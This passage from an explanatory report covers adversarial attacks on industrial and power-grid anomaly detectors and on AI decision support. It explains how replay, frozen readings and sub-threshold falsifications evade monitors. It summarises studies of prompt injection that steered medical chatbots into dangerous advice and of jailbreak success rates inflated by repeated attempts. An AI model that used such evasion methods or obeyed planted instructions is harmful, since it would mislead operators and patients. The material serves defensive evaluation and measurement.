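Constant values defeated the first three detectors. The extracted rules mostly describe what should happen when something changes, so none applied when every reading was frozen and the plant looked idle. Sensor readings also often stay the same in normal operation, so the detector had learned to treat unchanged readings as normal. The pressure predictor soon began predicting the constant value, and its errors disappeared.

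The random values varied too much to fool two of the detectors. With half the original spread, however, they cut the pressure predictor's recall to under 1 per cent, although no real pressure would behave like that. An attacker who controlled only four of the 43 sensors could cut the extracted rules' recall to about 1 per cent, using either constant values or replay.

The classifier resisted the attacks because it compared the three sensors with one another and with their own readings 100 time steps later. Erba and Tippenhauer confirmed this by removing one comparison at a time. A version given all three sensors at only one moment had a recall of 100 per cent without concealment and zero when each sensor was frozen at its median. A version given one sensor at two moments failed against all the crude attacks. A version trained only on normal data was as resistant as the original, which had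 also trained on examples of attacks, so those examples did not explain the resistance.

Even this classifier missed a replay of all three sensors. Its recall was 77 per cent when two sensors were replayed and 96 per cent when one was. Its perfect score may not carry over to a large plant, because it had only three sensors to compare and the data came from a simulator.

The failures should also be interpreted with caution. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild the rule-based detector and the pressure predictor because the original code was not available, and they couldn't reproduce the rule-based detector's published performance on the data its designers had used. They also acknowledge that a person looking at the readings would easily spot these attacks. But the designers had published good scores for all four detectors without testing them on a frozen signal. *Assessing Model-free Anomaly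 Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, a later version of the study covering six detectors, notes that designers validate such systems on public data containing a limited range of attacks.

### Access can replace knowledge

The three-meter network shows why replay can work so well. Suppose an attacker controls all three meters and replays the readings of 6, 1 and 7 recorded last week. These values add up correctly, so the residual is zero, and the estimate of x1 is wrong by three units. The attacker doesn't need to know H, or even which meter is which. Someone who knows H perfectly but controls only the first meter can't shift the estimate of x1 by more than about 0.58.

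An attacker with limited knowledge of the system can sometimes compensate with more access to its sensors, and vice versa. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer report that full knowledge let them completely evade many types of detector while changing fewer data samples than earlier black-box attacks needed.

Full access can also mean access to just one sensor. The water-level monitor and the pressure predictor each use a single sensor, so an attacker who reaches it controls all of the detector's input. Adding sensors helps only if the detector compares their readings.

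How much an attacker needs to know also depends on the goal. To hide sabotage, an attacker can report any normal state of the plant, and can usually take one from a recording. But an attacker who wants a grid operator to make a particular mistake has to produce a particular false estimate. If x1 has never been 8, no recording will show it at 8, and the attacker needs a reasonably accurate H to invent consistent readings. Keeping the network's details secret therefore protects better against attackers who want to cause a specific error than against those who want to hide sabotage.

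A tester can measure how much secrecy protects a given plant by running the test with and without inside knowledge while keeping the attacker's set of controlled sensors the same. For an intruder on one computer, the white-box attack left recall 24 percentage points lower than the black-box attack in the Singapore installation, but no lower in the simulation. Even the 24-point difference may overstate the benefit of secrecy, because a better black-box attack could reduce it.

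### Changing the grid before an attacker can learn it

By Kerckhoffs's principle, H is normally a poor secret because it is hard to replace. But some grids have devices that can adjust the reactance of a line, which lets the operator change H on purpose. Engineers call this a moving target defence.

Suppose the operator of the three meters changes the network so that the third meter reads 0.5·x1 + x2. With x1 at 3 and x2 at 2, the correct readings are now 3, 2 and 3.5. An attacker who still relies on the old rule adds one unit to the first and third readings, and reports 4, 2 and 4.5. The residual is 0.33, which is too small to set off the alarm. A falsification of more than 1.5 units does set it off, so the attacker can cause an undetected error in x1 of at most about 1.67 units, instead of five. A larger change to the network would expose smaller falsifications, but it would also move the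 grid further from its lowest-cost operation.

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tried to get strong protection by making small changes. They started with a neural network trained to recognise falsifications of the form Hc, which the residual check misses. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can defeat it with a small extra falsification of the same form. The researchers therefore replaced it with a pool of ten networks that vote. Each begins as a randomly altered copy of the original and trains on different examples, and some also train on attacks meant to fool the detector. The operator replaces the whole pool at intervals.

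The table shows the results on a simulated 14-bus grid. Preparation time is the time needed to build the networks, and extra cost is the increase in the cost of supplying the same demand.

| Defence | Attacks detected | Preparation time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks | 94.2% | 64 minutes | None |
| Small grid change | 9% | None | 0.1% |
| Large grid change | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
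| Small grid change and ten networks | Over 99% | 26 minutes | 0.1% |

Combining the ten networks with a small grid change takes less preparation than using the networks alone, because only one network has to train on attacks instead of six. The combination also detected over 99 per cent of attacks on simulated grids with 30 and 118 buses, while the grid change alone detected 2 and 5 per cent respectively.

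These figures depend on the attacker having outdated information. Chen and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, with full knowledge of the detector in use. But they computed the test attacks against the original neural network and, where the grid had changed, against the grid's old settings. The attacker never saw the new pool and did not adapt the attack to it.

The team also compared the moving defence with four fixed ones, including two kinds of adversarial training, and none of the four detected any attacks. The attacker had the latest parameters of the fixed defences but not the current parameters of the moving one, so the difference between zero and 99 per cent partly reflects what the attacker was allowed to know.

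Assuming that the attacker's information is out of date is fair if the attacker has stolen a copy of last week's settings, since the method is designed to make such information obsolete. The assumption is less convincing if the intruder is still inside the control centre and can read the new settings as soon as the operator installs them. An attacker who knows how the operator generates the pool, but not the random numbers, could also build many pools and look for a falsification that fools most of them, much as Athalye's team averaged over the random choices of image defences. Chen and colleagues did not test this, so 94.2 per cent may be well above what the pool would achieve against an adaptive attacker.

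How often the settings change also matters, because anyone who can read the meters can start learning the new H from the readings. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that a change every few hours is frequent enough. Training new networks doesn't delay the changes, since the operator can choose the next settings and train the next pool while the current ones are still in use.

### False readings with too little noise

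Two papers from 2026 use the attacker's lack of knowledge to detect the attack. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, consider attackers who have historical readings but no model of the grid. These attackers train a neural network on the historical readings and use it to replace live readings with invented ones. On simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses, the usual residual check caught at most 5 per cent of the attacks from three such networks, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

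The invented readings were too consistent, because real meters make small random errors that a neural network can't predict and so tends to leave out. In the three-meter network, real readings with errors of the usual size have a residual below 0.01 only about 3 per cent of the time, while invented readings that add up exactly always have a residual of zero. An ordinary check misses this because it flags only residuals that are too large.

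Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold, so that the alarm also sounds when the readings fit suspiciously well. This two-sided test caught 89 to 99 per cent of the attacks, with about 4 per cent false alarms. The typical attack's residual score was 4 to 44 times smaller than that of honest data. Standard outlier-detection programs caught at most 6 per cent of the attacks from the same residuals, because they flag data far from the normal range and these attacks were too close to its centre.

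The result depends partly on the meters' errors being uncorrelated and normally distributed. When the simulated errors broke either assumption, the two-sided test caught between 70 and 88 per cent of one type of attack. The researchers also checked whether an attacker could stop training early, while the invented readings were still slightly rough. Detection fell as low as 61 per cent, but at that stage the ordinary check also caught some of the attacks.

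The lower threshold would not detect an attacker who knows H and adds Hc to the live readings, because this leaves the meters' errors in place. It does catch attackers with plenty of access but little knowledge, whom the ordinary residual check misses. It may also catch the constant values that defeated Erba and Tippenhauer's detectors, though neither study tested this.

Li and colleagues built a detector that uses past readings to learn which combinations the grid's physical laws rule out, then measures how far new readings stray in those directions. They tested it on four simulated grids with 14 to 118 buses. The attacker could change every reading, and shifted the estimated state by more than 5 per cent while keeping the residual tiny. A standard outlier detector missed the attack on all four grids. Two neural-network detectors that track readings over time worked on the smallest grid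 but gave false alarms on the larger ones. The new detector responded clearly on all four when meter noise was no higher than is typical. At about eight times that noise level, the attacker could shift the state by 5 per cent undetected.

Li and colleagues argue that the defender has an advantage when both the attacker and the defender learn the grid's rules from old readings. Subtracting the average reading removes most of the error in the defender's estimate, but the attacker's error remains in the falsified data, so the attacker has to learn the rules more precisely. This advantage disappears if the attacker has the exact H, because the falsified data then contains no estimation error to find.

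Neither team tested an attacker who had adapted to its detector. Liu, Wu and Liu explicitly exclude such attackers and leave those who restore the missing noise to future work. An attacker who controls every meter may not need to restore the noise, because a genuine recording already contains the meters' errors. The recording of 6, 1 and 7 would pass both thresholds on the original three-meter network if it included ordinary noise. If the operator had since changed the third meter to read 0.5·x1 + x2, the same recording would leave a residual of about 2 and set off the alarm, but a recording made after the change would pass.

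## Whether false data changes the decision a person makes

Most of the tests described so far count an attack as a success if it gets past a detector or changes what a model reports. But the user of a decision-support system may notice the error, act on it or start ignoring the system. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, argue that fooling the model gets an attack only halfway to success. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on such attacks, published between 2021 and 2025, and found nine that dealt in any depth with the people involved. They narrowed the list by keywords and text similarity, so they may have missed some.

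Suppose the operator of the three-meter network starts a reserve generator whenever the estimate of x1 rises above 3.5. The true value of x1 is 3, and an attacker begins falsifying readings.

| Outcome | Example | What a test of the output records |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unmoved | The software discards the false reading and x1 stays at 3 | Attack failed |
| The model errs and the person catches it | The estimate jumps to 8, and the operator phones the substation before acting | Attack succeeded |
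| Both err | The estimate rises to 4, and the operator starts the generator for nothing | Attack succeeded |
| The person stops trusting correct output | After several false alarms, the operator ignores a genuine 4 | Nothing, because the output was correct |

A test of the output gives the same score to an error the operator catches and one that starts the generator. It can also misidentify the most dangerous attack. A worst-case tester would choose the report of 8, 2 and 10 because it produces the largest error in x1. But if x1 normally lies between 0 and 6, an operator has good reason to doubt an 8, while a 4 looks ordinary and is enough to start the generator. A false estimate of 3.4 would also be an error but wouldn't change the decision.

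Testing the output is still useful. A tester can run thousands of attacks on a model overnight without recruiting anyone, and the result doesn't depend on who was on shift. If no permitted falsification changes the output, users who trust it won't be misled by those falsifications. Few systems meet that standard, and for the rest the damage depends partly on what the user does.

### More errors, fewer wrong decisions

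Suppose two models each label 1,000 situations as safe or unsafe while under attack. Model A makes 50 errors that look like ordinary answers, and operators catch 20 per cent of them. Model B makes 100 errors, most of them absurd, and operators catch 90 per cent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong labels that operators catch | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 10 |

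Model A is the more accurate of the two, but it leads to four times as many wrong decisions.

This assumes that operators accept every correct label. Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, c the share of wrong labels that operators catch, and r the share of correct labels that they reject. With only two labels to choose from, an operator who rejects a correct one acts on the wrong one, so the share of wrong decisions is

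e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Model B's frequent errors may make operators distrust everything it produces. If they reject 30 of its 900 correct labels, the additional wrong decisions make Model B no better than Model A.

A test of the model alone measures only e. Measuring c and r takes people and a lot of their time. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 4 per cent rate of wrong decisions from a 1 per cent rate, a tester would need more than 400 decisions with each model, and more still if the same few operators made all of them. Operators who know they are being tested may also look harder for errors than they would on a normal shift.

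### Following a false input to the end of a game

Researchers can study the effects of false data beyond a system's output without recruiting participants. In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, measured how false inputs affected the result of a computer game.

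In the game, CyberStrike, a software agent controls four hackers trying to reach a target machine in a network of eight. Some machines defend others. A hacker who attacks a defended machine provokes a counterattack and is out for the rest of the game. One of the four can eavesdrop, which reveals a machine's defenders at no risk. The best strategy is to eavesdrop first, then take over undefended machines one by one until the target has no defenders left. The agents learned to play through reinforcement learning.

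At each step the agent receives 100 numbers describing the hackers, the machines and what it has discovered about who defends whom. Bissey's attacker could falsify one of these numbers at one step, without changing the network. The team recorded 10,000 moments of play and attacked each of the 100 numbers at each moment, using the gradient to push the agent towards a chosen bad move.

If the agent's move stayed the same, the team dropped the attack. If it changed, they played the game to the end and compared the result with that of the same game without the attack. They measured damage mainly by the change in the number of enemy machines still standing at the end. The method works equally well with other measures, such as the share of games won.

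The team ranked the 100 inputs by their average damage over all the moments. For one agent, eight of the ten most damaging inputs concerned which machines defend which. The most damaging input was the number recording whether machine 3 defends machine 2. An agent that has lost this information may attack machine 2 directly and lose a hacker, when it should have dealt with machine 3 first.

The timing also mattered. Falsifying that number in the first two steps tended to help the agent, which finished with fewer enemy machines standing than if nobody had interfered. The same falsification did the most damage at steps 10 and 15. A tester who counted every changed move as a successful attack would have included some that hurt the attacker. The team played out only the attacks that changed a move, so the ranking shows how much damage those attacks do but not how often an attack changes a move.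 A defender needs to know both to decide which input to protect.

Bissey and colleagues then tested whether attacks designed on one agent work on others. They trained three agents with one learning algorithm, A2C, and two with another, DQN, and tried attacks designed on each agent against the other four. The A2C agents changed their moves about equally often whichever agent the attack was designed on. Making an agent choose a particular move was harder. Attacks designed on the two DQN agents they targeted produced the intended move 45.8 per cent and 2.3 per cent of the time, but attacks designed on other agents never did. Attacks on the A2C agents rarely produced the intended move, whichever agent they were designed on. An attacker with access only to a substitute agent could therefore disrupt an A2C agent about as well as an attacker with full knowledge of it, but couldn't make a DQN agent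 choose a particular move.

The paper calls its subject decision support, but in the game the agent carries out its own decisions. A human player advised to attack machine 2 might remember that machine 3 defends it, or notice that the link had vanished from the display. But by step 10 the player would have received a run of sound recommendations and might have stopped checking them. The game can't show which effect is stronger. The game also has a final score, while staff in a control room or headquarters would first have to agree on what counts as a bad decision and how bad it is.

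### Wrong answers with good explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied how more than 200 people responded to wrong advice. Each participant saw questions with an AI's answers and explanations. Some of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had a language model write persuasive explanations for these. They assumed an attacker who can't change the question, the model or the answer, but can change the explanation, for instance by intercepting the text before it reaches the screen.

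Participants reported nearly as much trust in the wrong answers as in correct ones with ordinary explanations. Most based their trust on the explanation rather than the facts behind it. The most effective explanations resembled an expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning normal in the field. People were easier to mislead on medium and hard questions than on easy ones, and in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. Participants who were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI were the most susceptible.

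A language model that receives a falsified meter reading may cite it in support of a wrong conclusion. Precise figures were among the things that made participants trust an answer, so the spoofer may get a persuasive explanation without writing one, and operators will catch fewer errors as a result.

The experiment is weaker evidence about control rooms. Its main result is how much people said they trusted an answer, which doesn't directly show how many wrong decisions they would make. Trained operators can also check an estimate against other instruments or telephone someone. Highly educated participants relied more on their own knowledge, so experts might do better, but this is a guess until someone repeats the experiment with experts.

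### Fabricated details in medical cases

Several research groups have tested medical decision support by putting false information into a patient's case. For the best-known study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short cases, each containing one fabricated detail, such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Physicians checked the cases, and the team gave them to six language models, counting an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

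Error rates ranged from 50 to 82 per cent, depending on the model and the instructions. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66 to 44 per cent. The error rate of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the models' answers less random had no significant effect. These models are now old. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the group's 2026 follow-up, reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with some exceptions.

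The study tested models, not clinicians. Nobody used the answers to treat a real or simulated patient, so the error rates correspond to e in the formula above and don't measure c or r. A doctor who typed in the case might realise at once that the laboratory test doesn't exist, but one who received a summary generated from the hospital's records might not. A model can also elaborate on a fictitious sign and still recommend the right treatment. In *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from their own institution, Mount Sinai, the researchers call for human oversight to remain central, but they did not test how many of these errors it would catch.

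*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* came closer to measuring decisions, because its researchers counted dangerous recommendations. They planted hidden instructions, some backed by fake research and guidelines, in conversations between simulated patients and three commercial models. The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 trials, including 33 of the 36 that involved the most serious harm, such as recommending drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. No human patients or clinicians made decisions in this study either.

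*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviews such tests and marks some as unlike real practice because they rely on intentional misrepresentation. That objection is fair if the aim is to predict everyday errors, but a spoofing test needs to include intentional misrepresentation. A more useful objection for spoofing is that nobody has shown how an attacker would get the false detail into the record.

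### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake got as far as a military operation. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes and links to the report. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a US special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

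Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN did not say what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Standard's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*.

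Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* cites the incident in an argument about attacks on military data. But none of this coverage offers evidence that anyone falsified the data, so the incident should count as an ordinary error that fed into a decision, not spoofing.

The incident shows that "the person" in a decision-support system may be several people. The analyst and the commanders missed the error, and other officials caught it. A test that ended with the analyst would have shown that both the model and the human failed, while a test of the whole chain would have shown that the error was caught late. The standard format probably made the error harder to spot, because a reader would have had no obvious way to tell that the central claim came from a chatbot. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the US military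 has no common guidelines for catching them.

### Accurate reports and a fabricated video

In late 2025, two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency, ran an exercise that exposed experienced military planners to deliberately falsified information. NATO does not appear to have published its own account. The available account comes from Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting fabricated media and made the fakes for the exercise.

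In *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, Rauschenbach, the company's head of public-sector business, says the planners had detailed, verified reports showing no imminent threat, but also saw a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, they repeatedly ignored the reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in a fictional region because of it.

The post doesn't report how many planners took part, how many of them wanted to act, or what a comparison group did without the video. Some might have ordered the action anyway. The planners were also under time pressure and had hostile analysis tools mixed in with the genuine ones, so the video may not have been the only cause. Rauschenbach writes that the outcome was not a failure of training, but to establish this the organisers would have had to compare planners with different training. The recommended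 remedy, automated detection at every level of command, is the company's product. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats these claims, relying on the company's post.

If the account is roughly right, no test of the reporting system would have found this failure, because the verified reports were correct and the false data reached the planners by another route. To learn whether planners would make the right decision, a tester has to include their other sources of information, such as news channels and messages from colleagues.

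### When people stop trusting correct output

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August 2026 that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). He expected this to affect operations and make it harder for the United States to unite against an attack. Bradley was giving his opinion and presented no measurements, but his concern applies to spoofing because even a detected attack can make people doubt genuine data.

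Fan and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a simple model of this process, in which a simulated user works through a series of tasks with an AI system. The user's trust rises when the system does well and falls when it does badly. The user accepts the system's answer while trust is above a threshold and otherwise relies on their own judgement. In the simulation, the system is right 80 per cent of the time and the user 90 per cent. The table applies the paper's formulas to ten tasks, assuming that an attack always produces a wrong answer, and adds a less capable user for comparison.

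| Attacks | Wrong decisions, user right 90% of the time | Wrong decisions, user right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First task only | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Last task only | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| First and last, with trust returning after the fourth task | 3.3 | 3.9 |

When the user is better than the system, an attack on the first task leads to slightly fewer wrong decisions than no attack, because the user stops relying on a system that makes more mistakes than they do. The attacker does better to wait until the last task. With the less capable user, an attack on the first task does more harm than one on the last, and the lost trust causes slightly more extra errors than the attack itself. Many operators are in the less capable user's position, because nobody in a control room can estimate the condition of a large grid in their head. An operator who stops using the state estimator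 may have nothing equally good to replace it.

The simulation had no human subjects, and it assumes that users learn immediately how well the system did. An operator misled by readings that agree with one another may not find out for hours. In the simulation, trust also collapses after a single bad result. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation that came with it, and detecting repeated attacks reduced that trust only gradually.

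An attacker who wants to destroy trust can use falsifications that are otherwise useless. In the three-meter network, the report of 4, 2 and 5 always sets off the alarm, so a test of the detector would count every such attempt as a success for the defence. But if an intruder sends that report every night for a month and engineers find nothing wrong with the meters, the operator may raise the threshold from 0.5 to 1 to stop the alarms. The intruder could then falsify the first reading alone by up to 1.7 units, twice as much as before, without setting off the alarm.

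## What the scores from adversarial tests measure

An adversarial test produces a list of attacks and their outcomes. To turn the list into a score, the tester has to decide which attacks to include, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. Testers who decide differently can give the same system very different scores, and a buyer who compares their scores may choose the weaker system.

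### Accuracy, success rate and recall

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker tampers with them. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work, and testers of classifiers often count only attacks on inputs that the model originally got right. Suppose two models each label 1,000 situations as safe or unsafe, and the attack never turns a wrong label into a right one.

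| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on honest data | 960 | 700 |
| Correct under attack | 600 | 560 |
| Accuracy under attack | 60% | 56% |
| Correct labels overturned | 360 of 960 | 140 of 700 |
| Attack success rate | 37.5% | 20% |

The first model has the higher accuracy under attack, and the second has the lower attack success rate. Accuracy under attack is the share of labels that would be right if this attack hit every input. The attack success rate measures how much harm the attack adds to the model's ordinary mistakes. Neither predicts accuracy in normal use, when most data are genuine. If the attacker reaches one input in a hundred, the first model is right 95.6 per cent of the time and the second 69.9 per cent.

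The usual score for detectors is recall, which means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every reading has a recall of 100 per cent. Testers therefore fix the false-alarm rate first. In the three-meter network, with meter errors of the usual size, a threshold of 0.5 gives false alarms on 4.6 per cent of genuine readings and detects 62 per cent of attacks that add one unit to the first reading. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts false alarms to 0.3 per cent but lowers recall to 24 per cent.

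An operator can use these figures to estimate how many attacks of this kind the monitor would catch, but not how likely an alarm is to be genuine, because that depends on how common attacks are. If one set of readings in 1,000 is false, only about one alarm in 74 is genuine at the lower threshold.

### Performance against attack strength

Recall also depends on the size of the falsification the tester chose. Biggio and colleagues instead plot a curve of performance against attack strength. The tester picks the measure of strength, such as how far the attacker can shift a reading or how many features of a file they can change. A designer can then weigh the risk against the benefit of using machine learning at all. The table gives points on two such curves for the three-meter monitor, with recall as the measure of performance and a threshold of 0.5.

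| Units added | Recall, first reading only | Recall, first and third readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 62% | 4.6% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 4.6% |

When the attacker changes both readings, the monitor flags attacks no more often than it raises false alarms, however strong the attack. A tester who plotted only the first curve would conclude that large attacks are easy to catch, but that is true only when the attacker can reach just one meter or doesn't know how the third meter works.

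The curves for two monitors can also cross, with one monitor doing better against small changes and the other against large ones. The operator then can't tell which is the better choice without knowing which changes an attacker could make.

On the first curve, recall improves as the attack gets stronger. An attacker who can add two units would not, because adding half a unit is much safer. Adding a hundredth of a unit would be safer still but would achieve nothing. Recall doesn't measure harm, so it can't show by itself which of these choices is worst for the operator.

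### The damage an undetected attacker can do

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) replace recall with a different score because they assume an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold, and who always keeps the falsification small enough to avoid an alarm. Recall against this attacker is zero at every threshold, but a lower threshold can still limit the damage by forcing the attacker to make smaller changes. Their score is the largest harmful deviation that an undetected attacker can cause in a given time, set against the average time between false alarms.

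They prefer that average to a false-alarm rate because a rate is hard to interpret. At a rate of only 0.1 per cent, a detector that makes a decision every second would give 86 false alarms a day.

Suppose the three-meter monitor receives a set of readings every minute and the attacker can change a reading by up to five units. As before, the deviations do not include the meters' ordinary errors.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Largest undetected error in x1, first meter only | Largest undetected error in x1, first and third meters |
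|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 minutes | 0.58 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 6 hours | 0.87 | 5 |
| 1 | 11 days | 1.15 | 5 |

The operator can use this table to choose a threshold only if the attacker can reach just one meter, because no threshold helps against an attacker who can reach two. An operator who can tolerate an error of one unit would choose 0.75 and get about four false alarms a day.

Urbina and colleagues showed that recall can mislead, using a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage of the plant controls acidity by adding acid when a sensor reports a high pH. Their first detector, which used a simple linear model of the process, caught every attack they launched. They then designed attacks to stay below the detector's threshold. When the detector used a linear model, these attacks could push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filters and pipes, in less than three minutes. A more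 detailed nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes but did not prevent it. The comparison covered settings that gave a false alarm every couple of minutes, which would be far too often for a working plant.

Giving the detector a memory helped more. Most of the detectors in their survey of earlier work judge each reading separately. The alternative is to keep a running total of the gaps between the readings and the model's predictions:

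S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

Here r(k) is the latest gap, and δ is an allowance that stops ordinary errors from building up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a monitor predicts each reading of a tank's level from the previous one, and genuine readings differ from the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.25 units. A detector without memory sounds the alarm when a single gap between reading and prediction exceeds 0.75 units. A detector with memory keeps a running total of the gaps, subtracting an allowance of 0.25 for each reading, and sounds the alarm when the total exceeds 1. Both give a false alarm once every few hundred readings. Against the first detector, an attacker can set every reading 0.75 units above its prediction. Each prediction starts from the last false reading, so the errors add up, and after 60 readings the reported level is wrong by 45 units.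 Against the second, the attacker can exceed the prediction by 1.25 units once and then by only 0.25 each time, for a total error of 16 units after 60 readings.

In the real plant, a tank overflowed if the reported level was wrong by more than 0.3 metres. The detector without memory prevented overflows only at settings with very frequent false alarms. The detector with memory prevented them with a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The team estimated this average from eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one to 13 hours. Memory also helped on data from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, and in simulations of a power grid.

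The measured deviation may still be too low, because the team's attacker makes the most damaging change available at each step, and a patient attacker might do better by holding back early on. The result also depends on which deviation the tester records. In one of the grid simulations, the control system gradually corrected the effect of an attack on the equipment, leaving no deviation at the end, but the temporary deviation was large. A sudden change in frequency of more than half a hertz can permanently damage generators.

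The two halves of the score also need different kinds of evidence. False alarms are best counted on data from a working plant. Harmful deviations usually have to come from a test installation or a simulation, because no operator will let a tester sabotage a working plant. For Maven's video labels, someone would first have to define what counts as a harmful deviation.

### When two success rates are comparable

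The attack success rate remains the most common score for systems that have no physical deviation to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates are unsound. They treat a success rate as an estimate, just as a poll estimates support for a party. The threat model and the scoring method together define what the rate estimates. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, how often each of the attacker's possible goals comes up, and conditions such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the system. The scoring method includes how many attempts each goal gets.

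Two rates support a conclusion about which system is safer only if they estimate matching quantities and each test measures its quantity accurately. A larger sample would not fix a mismatch between the quantities, which the researchers compare to a medical trial that measures three-year survival on one treatment and two-year survival on another.

Suppose two companies sell monitors for the same grid. Each hires a tester, who takes several hundred recorded situations and tries in each one to shift an estimate by one unit without triggering an alarm. The first tester makes one attempt per situation, while the second makes 50 and counts a success if any of them works.

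| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the company's test | 1 | 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 5% | 64% |
| Rate with one attempt each | 5% | 2% |
| Rate with the best of 50 each | 92% | 64% |

Monitor B looks far worse in the reported figures but is better on either measure. The table assumes that every attempt on a given monitor has the same chance of success, p, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

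1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A buyer can't rely on this formula to convert one score into the other. Monitor A would have a one-attempt score of 5 per cent if every situation carried a 5 per cent risk, and 50 attempts would then succeed 92 per cent of the time. It would have the same score if attacks always worked in one situation out of 20 and never in the rest, but then 50 attempts would succeed no more often than one. With a one-attempt score of 5 per cent, the best-of-50 score could therefore be anything from 5 to 92 per cent.

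The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat. An intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm in a staffed control room may get only one attempt. Someone with a stolen copy of the monitor can make thousands of attempts in private and use only the best.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. A widely cited study reported that its new method succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for an established one. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, while the established one had only one. An attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

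The team also put 160 harmful requests to one model without a jailbreak, repeating each request 50 times with the model set to give highly random answers. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88 per cent. The two studies used different scoring software, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may have come from repetition.

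Even when the quantities match, the scorer may misjudge the outcomes. If α is the true success rate, the expected score is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks on two monitors each succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the scorer recognises 90 per cent of the successes. If it miscounts 2 per cent of failures on one monitor and 10 per cent on the other, their scores will be 10.8 and 18 per cent. The second monitor looks much weaker, but only because its failures are harder to score.

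Such errors can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which an attack scored 24 per cent against one of Anthropic's Claude models and 40 per cent against another when a set of rules did the scoring, but 64 and 36 per cent when a language model did. The test cases can also be wrong. One benchmark had ten requests that supposedly broke a company's policy on political activities, but the team judged that only one clearly did. A spoofing test would have the same flaw if it counted every false estimate as a success, even one too small to change the operator's decision.

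All their examples come from chatbots, but the arithmetic applies to any attack success rate. They exempt red-team exercises that look for new kinds of failure without trying to measure how common those failures are. A red team that gets a control room to accept one dangerous false reading doesn't need a success rate to show that the system has a flaw.

### No successes in 300 attempts

The static test of the three-meter monitor recorded no successes in 300 attempts, but that does not mean that the next attack is certain to fail. If each attack has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when

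p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

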